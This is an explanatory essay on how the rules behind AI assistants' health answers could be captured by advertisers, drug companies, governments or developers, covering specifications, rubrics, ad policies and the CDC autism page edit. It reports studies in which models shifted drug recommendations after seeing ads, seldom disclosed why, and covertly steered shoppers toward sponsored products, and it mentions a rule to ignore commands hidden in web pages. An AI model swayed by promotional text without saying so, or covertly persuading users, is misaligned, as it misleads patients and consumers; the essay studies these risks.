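# How the rules for AI health and safety answers can be captured, and how to guard them

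## What are AI content policies, and what would it mean to capture one?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its answers using a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to carry on a conversation. People ask it health questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe in pregnancy, whether two painkillers can be taken together, or how much salt is too much. Before anyone asks, staff at the company behind the assistant decide how the model should handle disputed claims, when it should decline to answer, which organizations it should rely on, and what may appear beside the answer. These rules, some published and some internal, are the assistant's content policy.

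Economists and political scientists use the term "capture" for cases where an interested party gets rules meant to serve the public to serve its own interests instead. Most of their cases concern government regulators and the industries they oversee, such as railways, trucking and banks. An AI developer is a private company, not a regulator, but its rule on alcohol or statins can reach more people than a ministry's leaflet. OpenAI's October 2025 rules for model behaviour refer to systems that interact with "hundreds of millions of users" (OpenAI, 2025). Brewers, drug companies, health ministries and the developers themselves can all gain from how such a rule is worded.

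### The layers behind a health answer

Outsiders can most easily read the behaviour specification, a developer's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, firms that build apps on its models give instructions within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

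OpenAI settles conflicts between instructions with a ranking it calls the chain of command. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI, but can vary by product or by the user's age. App builders' instructions rank next, followed by users' instructions. Guidelines rank last and are weak defaults that the model may drop when the context suggests it. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

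Objectivity, which matters most for a disputed health question, sits fairly low in the ranking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places truthfulness and objectivity among the user-level defaults, which an explicit instruction can override. The October revision kept that arrangement. The model should not slant an answer because it guesses the user would like that, but a user or an app builder may explicitly ask it to take a side. This protects someone who types a question into ChatGPT more than someone who uses an app whose builder has told the model to take a side, though OpenAI's separate usage policies may forbid the worst cases. OpenAI also binds its own consumer products to extra commitments, including easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages app builders to follow these commitments but does not require them to.

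Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the document, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI says the departments that weigh in include legal, communications and global affairs, as well as research and safety. Outsiders can comment, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports pilot studies with about 1,000 people, but the company alone decides. The public gets the finished text and a log of changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. Several concern health: guidance on delusions and mania, rules on substance misuse for teenage users, and a clarification of how to handle false or unsupported premises, as in the question "Why does red wine prevent heart attacks?"

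Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its specification a constitution and published its present approach in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). The company describes the document as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and wants all other guidance and training to agree with it. *Claude's Constitution* is written primarily for the model itself, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec chiefly for human readers. Anthropic credits many contributors inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models. One of the human writers, Carlsmith, speaks for himself about the work in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as an appeal to character and virtue, and he thinks the contrast has widened. The difference affects how outsiders can check for undue influence. They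 can compare two versions of a rule line by line, but where a developer relies on the model's judgement, training could change how the model talks about alcohol without any change to the constitution's text.

Neither document is the whole policy. Anthropic has some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit its constitution. OpenAI says that the Spec leaves out parts of its training and some internal policy distinctions, and that its models do not yet fully follow the text. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same admission about the October version. Outsiders confuse the rules for customers with the rules for models. After OpenAI revised its usage policies in October 2025, a rumour spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer give medical advice. The Decoder reported that OpenAI denied this, saying that the usage policies bind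 customers and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

A model's answers also depend on its training data. It learns most of what it can say about alcohol from journal articles, news, government pages and forum posts, and the developer's researchers choose, filter and weight that text. Outsiders may get a general description of the data but seldom a list. Later training on example conversations changes the answers again. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained one model to respond better to people in distress and credited the guidance of "mental health experts", without naming them in the notice.

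Grading rubrics are the written criteria by which people or other models score answers. The best-known public set for health is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote its criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points. A grading model checks which criteria an answer meets, adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total. OpenAI chose the physicians and the design, but HealthBench is unusually open because anyone can download it. Developers can also use rubrics of this form in training, to reward some answers over others, but they mostly keep those rubrics private.

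The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A developer can change it in an afternoon, without retraining the model. The October 2025 Spec says that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages", and that firms that build apps may not know what OpenAI has inserted above their own instructions. OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity", but nobody outside the company can check its intentions. In January 2026 it announced a system prompt change that made one model more conversational, and the notice described the effect but did not give the wording. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its consumer apps.

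When an assistant searches the web, the developer's product staff have usually chosen the search engine, the ranking and perhaps a list of preferred publishers. Readers see the links under an answer but not the pages that were left out. The Model Spec offers a partial defence by requiring the model to treat a web page as information and ignore commands hidden in the text. This stops hidden commands from making the model praise a brand of gin, but it doesn't protect against a page that gives a slanted account of the evidence on gin. Advertising rules, finally, belong to the product more than to the model. The developer's commercial staff decide who may buy space beside an answer. The public can read the policy and see the advertisements, but can't see how the system matches them to people.

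### "How much alcohol is safe?"

Official bodies give different advice about drinking. The World Health Organization declared in January 2023 that no level of drinking is safe for health. Since 2016, the United Kingdom's chief medical officers have advised adults to stay within 14 units a week, about six pints of ordinary beer. American guidelines used to set a limit of two drinks a day for men and one for women, but the January 2026 edition dropped the numbers and advised people to drink less. An AI assistant has to handle these differences somehow, and each layer that shapes its answer gives interested parties a chance to influence it. The entries below are hypothetical.

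| Layer | A drinks company could | A health ministry could | The developer could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | Lobby for "balance" on alcohol and cancer | Ask to be the named authority | Keep the rule vague to avoid lawsuits |
| Training data | Fund studies that the model will absorb | Publish or withdraw official pages | Drop or favour whole classes of source |
| Grading rubric | Pay the physicians who write the criteria | Supply its own limit as the right answer | Reward answers that keep people chatting |
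| System prompt | Build an app that stresses "responsible drinking" | Request wording in private | Add a line for every user overnight |
| Choice of sources | Push industry-funded sites up the rankings | Press for its own site to come first | Prefer publishers with whom it has contracts |
| Advertising rules | Buy the space | Restrict or permit the trade | Admit new kinds of advertiser |

The routes through research and official guidance require no contact with an AI company. In the 2010s the US National Institutes of Health planned a large trial, funded mostly by brewers and distillers, that would assign some adults to a drink a day and others to none. It ended the trial in June 2018, after an advisory group found that staff had courted the industry and that the early contacts appeared to have biased the scientific case towards finding a benefit. If the trial had been completed, its result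 would have entered every assistant's training data and search results without any developer changing a rule. Source deference, a rule that treats a named body as the authority, creates a similar route. A model that deferred to American guidelines would have given a numerical limit on drinking in December 2025 but not in February 2026, although the research had barely changed.

A change to a rubric would be harder to spot than either. Suppose the rubric for the alcohol question has four criteria: plus 8 for saying that cancer risk rises even at low intake, plus 5 for giving the national limit, plus 4 for asking about pregnancy or medicines, and minus 6 for claiming that moderate drinking protects the heart. The highest possible score is 17. An answer that gives the limit, asks about pregnancy or medicines, claims a heart benefit and leaves out cancer scores 5 + 4 − 6 = 3 points, or 18%. Without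 the heart criterion, the same answer scores 9 out of 17, or 53%. Without the cancer criterion as well, it scores 9 out of 9. If the developer trains on that rubric, the model learns to prefer the answer a brewer would write, while the public specification still includes a commitment to objectivity.

### Conflict of interest and capture

A physician who takes a brewer's fee and then writes rubric criteria on alcohol has a conflict of interest, whatever she writes. The standard definition in medicine goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who distinguished a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary interest, such as money. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine refined it, defining a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one.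 Non-financial interests, such as loyalty to an employer or to a theory one has long defended, can create the same risk.

By that definition, AI developers have conflicts of interest, and they partly acknowledge them. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company as a goal in itself, and it cites a "potential conflict of interest" as the reason for not steering users towards paid plans. The document that sets out these rules also lists protecting the company's licence to operate from legal and reputational harm as one of the company's three aims. This aim is a secondary interest in the textbook sense. It may well benefit users, since a company that fears lawsuits has reason to check the dosages its models give. It could also lead to an answer about alcohol that is too vague to be useful because it was written to avoid offence.

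Capture goes further than conflict of interest because it requires an effect on the rule itself. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few firms and costs each member of the public very little, so the firms organise and the public does not even find out. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railway hauls were long, because trucks took less of the railways' trade there. The same reasoning applies to a sentence about alcohol, where softer wording would be slightly less accurate for each reader but could be worth real money to a trade association.

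*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the economics that followed and gives capture a broad meaning, in which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, and a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The models it discusses show how capture can work through information. A legislature relies on an agency to find out whether a monopoly's costs are low, so that it can cut the price. If the agency finds proof of low costs and reports it, the firm loses its surplus profit, so the firm will pay anything up to that profit for silence. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting, or by reducing the profit the firm has to protect. AI health policy has the same weakness, with the public in the place of the legislature, a developer's health policy staff in the place of the agency and a drinks company in the place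 of the firm. The public relies on the staff's judgement but cannot see what the staff know. Capture can also take a cruder form, without payment, when a company owns the only long-term data on its product and the rule-maker depends on what the company chooses to share.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, eds., 2013) offers the definition that best fits content policies. Regulation is captured when an industry intentionally acts to direct it, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars find capture far too readily, often only because an industry liked the outcome. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule, from weak capture, where the rule still helps but less than it should. Capture of an alcohol rule would probably be weak, because an assistant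 that plays down the risk of breast cancer but still warns against drinking in pregnancy does more good than one that declines to answer.

In the same book, James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook. They favour people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they meet socially, without anyone paying or threatening them. This seems the most likely form of capture in a young industry where the same few hundred specialists move between companies, universities and government. It is also the hardest to prove, and it is hard to reconcile with a definition of capture that requires intent.

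*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 academic capture, nine information management, seven cultural capture through status and seven media capture. These counts reflect what the experts believe, not how often each happens. The experts described AI companies capturing government, but for content policies the companies are also the target, and most of the same routes still work. Agenda-setting would mean deciding which health questions get a specific rule at all, and academic capture would affect the model through the literature it learns from.

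The best reason to think a company's content policies can be captured is that developers have said whom the policies are for. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue, and people rely on health answers on roughly those terms. A critic could fairly object that a government agency owes the public something by law, while a company's rules for its own product serve the company to begin with, so there is nothing to capture. The public commitment does provide a standard to judge by, but a weaker one than a statute, because the company can rewrite it.

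### A test with four parts

We can call a content policy captured if four things are true. First, some party has something to gain from the policy apart from the good of users. Second, that party influenced the rule through some route, such as money, access, control of information or a shared outlook. Third, the rule shifted towards what the party wanted and stayed there. Fourth, users lost by it, because the answers they get are now less accurate, less complete or less useful for their own decisions. The test does not require intent, so that it can cover cultural capture. In the alcohol example, all four conditions would hold if a brewer paid the physicians who deleted the cancer criterion from the rubric, and the model then stopped mentioning cancer.

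An honest error looks the same as capture from the outside. A developer's staff might delete the cancer criterion because they misread a review, and readers would lose just as much. But no interested party would have caused the deletion, and the remedy would be to correct the mistake, not to change how physicians are chosen.

Persuasion by evidence differs from capture only in the last finding, the effect on users. If a brewer sends the developer a sound new trial and the developer softens its rule as a result, there is a party, a route and a shift, but users are better informed than before. Treating every contact with industry as capture would shut out people who often know the product best. However, it matters a good deal whether the developer saw all the trials or only the one the brewer chose to send.

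Lawful regulation can resemble capture, because a state that requires or forbids a warning about alcohol changes the rule on purpose and may leave users worse off. The difference is that the state acts in the public's name, through a published law that binds every developer and that a court can review. Under the October 2025 Spec, a model that leaves something out because of a local law must tell the user what kind of information it left out and why. A private request from a minister, made to spare the government embarrassment, has none of these features. A law can also be captured, which was Stigler's original subject. In that case the fault lies with the legislature, because the developer has only obeyed the law.

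The test is hardest to use where experts disagree, because showing either a shift or a loss requires a baseline. Before the 2026 American guidelines, the government had two reviews of alcohol. A National Academies committee reported in December 2024, with moderate certainty, that moderate drinkers died at a lower rate than people who had never drunk, but it also found more breast cancer among the moderate drinkers. A separate federal panel, in a draft of January 2025, put the lifetime risk of dying from alcohol at 1 in 1,000 for people who take more than seven drinks a week and 1 in 100 for those who take more than nine. Critics attacked the National Academies committee over early nominees with industry funding, and drinks trade groups accused the federal panel of bias against alcohol. Suppose a developer now changes its rule from "no safe level" to "low risk within the national limit". The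 change would please the industry, but the new rule would be well within the range of expert opinion, so nobody could show from that change alone that users had lost anything.

A run of decisions is better evidence of capture than any single one, which is presumably why Carpenter and Moss wrote "consistently or repeatedly". If experts were evenly split on ten questions and a developer decided each on its merits, industry's preferred side would win nine or more of them about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). Such a record would justify a close look at how the developer made the decisions, but it would not prove capture. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that industry is right no more often than its critics, and a drinks company would dispute the second assumption.

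## How can commercial interests influence an assistant's health answers?

OpenAI has published a series of decisions of this kind in its advertising rules. It issued the rules in March 2026, a month after it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, and by late November it had revised them seven times and logged each revision. Advertisers are the most visible of the businesses that can gain from a health answer, but there are others. Drug and supplement companies can also write web pages for an assistant to find and repeat, and the developer has its own revenue at stake.

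### From a ban to a list of approved advertisers

In January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers, and put users' trust ahead of revenue. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on February 9, with logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Under the terms in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisements could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

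The blanket exclusion of health lasted less than three months. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), since April conversations about medical, legal and financial advice are "no longer categorically blocked from ads by default". OpenAI called this a more precise approach and kept its ban on advertising in sensitive conversations. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* notes that the company has updated the February announcement three times, most recently in August, without correcting the sentence about health. Leaving that sentence uncorrected is careless, but the policy change probably didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had limited the exclusion to the test period and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. The commitment it described as permanent was the independence of answers.

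The current wording is narrower. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the help page for users, rules out advertisements near "personal health", where the launch statement had "health", and it drops the word "regulated". OpenAI's systems decide whether a conversation may carry an advertisement by considering the subject, whether it is central to the discussion, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A man who writes that his father has kidney failure and asks what he can eat should see no advertisement, because the policy protects conversations about a sensitive health condition in the user, a relative or a close friend. Someone who asks whether magnesium helps people sleep has not disclosed a sensitive situation, so a supplement company could probably advertise under the reply. People often ask disputed health questions in this general form, such as whether statins are worth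 taking or whether seed oils are bad for you, without mentioning a diagnosis.

Separate rules cover who may buy the space. The July revision specified the health categories OpenAI may approve, case by case and only in the United States: dietary supplements, consumer medical devices and apps, medical tests, dental and vision services, health insurance, hospitals and urgent care, minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, and disease awareness campaigns that do not advocate a policy. Prescription drugs are not on the list, but drug companies have long paid for disease awareness campaigns that describe a condition and tell people to ask a doctor, without naming the product they sell for it. OpenAI warns that companies whose main business is healthcare may be ineligible, so its reviewers would have to decide whether a drug company could run such a campaign in ChatGPT.

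OpenAI still refuses advertisements for alcoholic drinks, tobacco, vaping, cannabis and psychedelics, so a brewer can't currently buy the space under an answer about safe drinking. It also refuses advertisements for unapproved medical products, experimental therapies, invasive procedures, diet pills, detox programmes and health coaching. OpenAI bans advertisements from government bodies too, including public service announcements. As a result, a supplement company can apply to advertise beside a question about the immune system, but a health ministry can't promote a vaccination campaign there.

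OpenAI's changelog says the September revision clarified the company's right to decline advertisements that conflict with its "advertising principles, business interests, or competitive position". The policy itself is broader and lets OpenAI refuse an advertisement for any reason. Publishers commonly keep such a right, and it does not affect the assistant's answers. However, it would let OpenAI reject advertisements for a rival's medical chatbot on commercial grounds alone, and users would not know that the rival had tried to advertise to them.

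It is hard to say how often advertisements appear near health questions. SE Ranking, a company that sells advertisement tracking, collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on July 23. It found advertisements on 25.94% of all responses and 28.69% of those in its healthcare category. Search Engine Journal cautions that SE Ranking itself classed these commercial questions as healthcare, and that the company's report leaves out the list of prompts. The healthcare figure therefore can't show whether any advertisement appeared in a conversation that the rules protect, but it suggests that by July health had become an ordinary advertising market in ChatGPT.

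Google also sells advertising in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. SE Ranking found advertisements there on only 2.64% of healthcare queries. It had collected the Google data three weeks earlier, using keywords chosen to trigger Google advertisements, which if anything should have raised Google's rate. The comparison is rough because the healthcare category contained just 91 advertisements.

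### Does the loosening count as capture?

The first and third parts of the four-part test are easy to meet. OpenAI gains from a wider market. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year on August 31. The April change moved the rule towards that interest, and the rule has stayed there. The second part, a route of influence, adds little to the test when the party that gains also writes the rule. It would matter more if health advertisers had asked for the change, but the changelog includes no reasons or names.

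The case is weakest on the fourth part, a loss to users. If OpenAI keeps answers separate from advertisements, as it says it does, an advertisement below an answer does not make the answer less accurate. Users could still lose if they read a careful reply about the weak evidence for a supplement and then bought it from the advertisement underneath. OpenAI's early evidence does not show whether this happens. In March, before it opened medical conversations to advertisers, it reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people seldom dismissed them. People can also trust an advertisement that misleads them. Some users may benefit from advertisements, such as those looking for an urgent care clinic or comparing dental insurance, and the revenue helps pay for a free service.

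The seven revisions do not settle the question either. By OpenAI's own descriptions, at least two of them lifted earlier restrictions, on advice conversations in April and on legal services in August, and most of the others clarified the policy or added detail. But a policy that starts close to a total ban can hardly change except by loosening, so the loosening is weak evidence of undue influence. OpenAI had a conflict of interest and resolved it in its own favour, on a point where it had told users to expect change, but calling that capture would require evidence of harm.

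### What a drug advertisement does to a model's choice

Harm would be much easier to show if advertisements changed the answers themselves. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested whether they do in an experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026. The details here come from Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026) and Jeannot's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a physician's summary in French.

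The team gave 33 physician-written clinical cases to the February 2026 versions of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. It received the case either alone or immediately after a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as paid. The advertisement described the product but contained no instruction to recommend it. The patient's details and the treatment options were the same with and without the advertisement. The team analysed 258,559 responses.

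The models chose the drug in question in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it, or about one extra recommendation for every eight questions. In four combinations, the share rose from 0 to 100%. Two models, for example, chose dapagliflozin for heart failure only when they were shown an advertisement for it, and then did so every time.

The average hides large differences between developers. Jeannot reports that all three Gemini models moved by more than 20 points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18. The three most advanced Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect. The cause is uncertain, but the result indicates that susceptibility to advertising is not a fixed property of language models. Developers can presumably reduce it through training if they look for it.

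Readers would have had little chance of noticing the advertisement's influence. When the models explained their choice in free text, they mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of responses. The rate ranged from 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for responses that chose another drug. The models' stated confidence did not change.

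Advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or of plainly inferior drugs. They mostly shifted the choice among treatments that a doctor could defend. That makes the influence less dangerous but also harder to detect, because either answer would pass an ordinary accuracy test. Patients might still lose something, since acceptable drugs can differ in price, side effects and convenience. The team did not measure prescriptions, costs or health outcomes. The two accounts of the study conflict on funding, with Shryock listing support from two federal grant-makers and Jeannot writing that there was none.

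### Does ChatGPT work that way?

In ChatGPT, advertisements usually appear below the finished reply, not where the experiment put them. OpenAI says that they run on systems separate from the chat model, that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses, and that the model can't see the advertisements by default. According to EconoTimes, the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, looks for matching advertisements, and uses a language model to interpret the chat and suggest candidates. If the advertising service fails, the user still gets a reply on time. If these descriptions are accurate, advertisements in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation can't influence the answer in the way that Omar's team tested.

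One exception is a menu option called "Ask ChatGPT", which shares an advertisement with the model so the user can ask about it. OpenAI says advertisers do not influence these responses either. The experiment is a reason to doubt that, since the answers from OpenAI's models shifted when they were given advertisements that contained no instructions. A user who deliberately questions an advertisement may well get a more critical answer than the models gave in the clinical cases. But ChatGPT can also refer back to the exchange in later chats if the user has turned on that setting.

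The experiment differs from real use in other ways. The researchers asked a single question per conversation and offered a fixed choice of prescription drugs, which are not on OpenAI's list of health advertisers it may approve. They also wrote the advertisement into the prompt themselves. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, argues that researchers should test the web interfaces that consumers use, because consumers don't normally ask for product advice through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The study draws on 117 real shopping questions and covers the web and API versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, along with Google's AI Overviews. It notes that the same request can return different products when repeated. Testing the real interface matters even more for advertising, because OpenAI shows advertisements on only two of ChatGPT's plans.

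The experiment shows why it matters to keep advertisements separate from a model's answers. If a developer or a firm that builds a health app put sponsored text into the prompt, many of these models would lean towards the sponsor without being told to, and most of the time they would not mention why. The experiment does not show that advertisements are changing what ChatGPT tells people about drugs. OpenAI has described in some detail how it keeps the two separate, but outsiders have only its word that the separation holds. Omar's team recommends that developers test their systems with and without promotional content, and OpenAI could publish such a comparison for ChatGPT.

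An app builder could go further and instruct the model to sell. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two preregistered randomised studies with 2,012 participants and five leading models. Participants shopped in a realistic online setting, under conditions that ranged from ordinary search placement to covert persuasion by the model. The models were highly effective at steering people towards sponsored products, and participants were largely unaware of it. Labels like those in online shops did not make the persuasion clear to them, and researchers have found the same weakness when human advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Participants found the debriefing, which described the experiment as a study of manipulation, more informative than the labels.

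These people were shopping, not asking about an illness, so the size of the effect may not carry over to health. The result still matters for OpenAI's promise to label every advertisement, because a label tells readers that a box beneath an answer is an advertisement but would help them much less if the influence were inside the answer. The boxes also vary. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the advertising-industry body NAI, includes ChatGPT screenshots from May 2026 in which one advertisement has a link explaining advertising and personalisation and another does not.

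### Pages written for models to find

When an assistant searches the web, the text of the pages it finds enters the model's prompt before the model answers. Omar's team put the drug advertisement in the same position, so the experiment may reveal more about web search than about ChatGPT's advertising business. The Model Spec's rule about hidden commands would not have helped, because the advertisements contained none. They only described a product favourably, as most company websites do. An assistant searching the web does have one advantage, because a search normally returns several pages, some of which will disagree, whereas the models in the experiment read a single advertisement.

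Marketing consultants call writing for these searches generative engine optimisation. BriefGlance's *Pharma's $8B Blind Spot* describes a report that urges drug companies to rely less on television advertising and invest in "citable content", so that AI answers represent their products accurately and favourably. This is promotional material, and better evidence of what consultants are selling to drug companies than of what the companies have bought. The same content may also be both accurate and favourable. A manufacturer often knows more than anyone else about its product's doses and interactions, and a clear page on those would improve an assistant's answer. Comparisons between products are more of a problem, because each company has reason to publish the trials in which its own drug did better and not mention the rest.

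Models already favour products that are easy to find online. In *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, Wanjek (2026) describes an experiment in which Sato and colleagues gave five models more than 177,000 invented patient scenarios covering 123 combinations of disease and drug. Each scenario named the active ingredient, so the model had only to choose a product containing it. American regulators had approved an average of 5.5 products for each ingredient, yet a single product received an average of 97.5% of the first choices. The favoured products were mostly brand names, products prominent in Google searches, and those with their own Wikipedia pages.

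When Sato's team replaced the real mix of prescriptions with the models' choices, projected yearly pharmacy costs rose by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. Asking the models to prefer cheaper or generic products helped somewhat, but their choices still concentrated on a few names. The five models largely agreed, so a patient who checked one assistant's recommendation against another's would have gained false reassurance.

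The models may have picked up this preference from their training data, because a brand-name product usually reaches the market years before its generic copies and journalists and researchers have written more about it. The finding therefore doesn't show that drug companies influenced the models on purpose. On the four-part test, companies gain and patients may lose, but nobody has identified a route that a company used. Still, if one product gets nearly all the recommendations for an ingredient, its competitors have a strong incentive to try to get into the text that models draw on, and they gain very little from coming second.

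The style of that text matters as well as its quantity. In February 2026 Omar, Eyal Klang and others published a study of how readily language models accept medical misinformation in clinical notes and on social media. According to the health-industry outlet HLTH (2026), Klang says the models tend to treat confident clinical language as true without checking whether it is accurate. A company that wants a model to repeat its claims therefore has reason to write them in the style of a hospital record or a journal abstract, and many drug companies employ people who can do this. Mount Sinai's press release on the study, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, quotes a co-author who calls for built-in safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact.

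This inference goes beyond the study, which concerned false claims. Pharmaceutical marketing in regulated markets more often uses true claims chosen to make the product look good. A model that accepts a false statement because it sounds clinical will probably also accept a true but one-sided statement, but that needs a separate test. The February study and the advertising experiment also share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by a separate team would be.

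The same weakness could affect the review of advertisements. OpenAI reviews most advertisements with automated systems, including language models, and passes some to human reviewers according to severity, confidence or risk. A supplement advertisement full of clinical phrases might mislead a reviewing model for the reasons Klang describes. OpenAI says restricted categories may get additional checks, such as manual review, and that health advertisers need individual approval. These measures should catch some of the misleading advertisements.

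A developer could reduce an assistant's exposure to commercial pages by limiting its searches on health questions to approved publishers. This would exclude most marketing, but also much independent research and many patients' accounts of their experiences. Companies would then try to influence the approved publishers, which would include journals that publish industry-funded trials.

### What the developer stands to gain

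OpenAI promises that advertising does not influence the model's answers, but what the model says does affect which advertisements users see. The advertising system reads the current conversation to choose what to show, and for users who have personalisation switched on, OpenAI lists the model's own replies among the signals. If someone asks what helps with tiredness, a reply that discusses iron tablets could lead to an advertisement for supplements, while a reply that recommends a blood test could lead to one for a testing company. If the reply asks about low mood and the user describes depression, the placement rules should keep advertisements out altogether.

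A developer can earn different amounts from answers that are equally correct, even if no advertiser has access to the model. Suppose it tests two versions of a model on the public. Users rate them equally, but one version mentions products slightly more often and brings in 5% more advertising revenue. A manager who picks that version moves the developer's health answers towards what sells, without taking a bribe or telling anyone to slant an answer. Several such choices could add up to a large change that nobody could trace to a single decision.

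OpenAI's stated principles rule this out. The company pledges to put trust ahead of revenue and says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Separate computer systems are not enough to keep to these principles, because the people who choose between versions of a model would also have to ignore, or never see, what each version earns. OpenAI's public descriptions of the separation cover software and advertisers, but not which of its own staff see revenue figures when they judge a model.

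In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant advertisement first. Its help page now says that the ranking also takes account of advertisers' bids. Search engines have sold advertising on similar terms for two decades, and the change does not alter any answer. But when a user asks about supplements, the company that can bid the most is the one with the best profit margin, which is no guide to whether its product works.

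OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* also promotes ChatGPT to marketers as a place where "discovery, consideration, and decision-making come together in a single experience". That is a fair description of how people use it, and a reason for caution when the decision is about health. Someone who once read a leaflet, thought about it overnight and then asked a pharmacist may now go from first reading to decision in one conversation, with an advertisement at the bottom.

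Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no advertisements, while users of the free plan can turn them off only by accepting fewer messages and losing some features. A person with a chronic illness and little money may need many messages, and so has the strongest reason to keep the advertisements on. The placement rules should protect that person's most sensitive conversations, but they still allow advertising on general questions about diet, supplements and tests.

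Other developers have commercial ties, including some that do not depend on showing advertisements. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* cites Jazlan and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity share consumer data directly with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics. Although sharing data does not slant an answer, it gives a developer business partners with an interest in what its users ask about.

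## How can governments influence what an assistant says about health and safety?

Government departments publish many of the pages that assistants cite on health, and they buy AI models for their own staff. Ministers can also threaten a developer with an investigation or a new law. Since September 2026, the American government has also run its own public assistant. A health minister can't buy the space under ChatGPT's answer about a vaccine, however, because OpenAI refuses advertisements from government bodies.

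### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, told parents on its website that researchers had found no link between vaccine ingredients and autism. In November 2025 it removed that statement, wrote that "'Vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim" and accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. According to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, devised the change and told an employee in the acting director's office to make it. Earlier changes had gone through specialists at two CDC centres, but the appointees did not consult them. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines,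 later told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the edit.

The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. Axios (2025) traced this to a deal with Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee. Kennedy had promised him during the confirmation process not to remove government vaccine guidance. The heading contradicted the text beneath it, so a reader or a search program could pick up either message.

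HHS's spokesman justified the edit by saying that studies "have not definitively ruled out potential associations" and that agencies had dismissed research on possible biological mechanisms. The first claim is true in a narrow sense, because no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero. If the CDC required such proof, it could never call any medicine safe. But studies can limit how large an effect could be. In 2019 Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children and found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02. At the top of that range, the vaccine would raise the rate by 2%.

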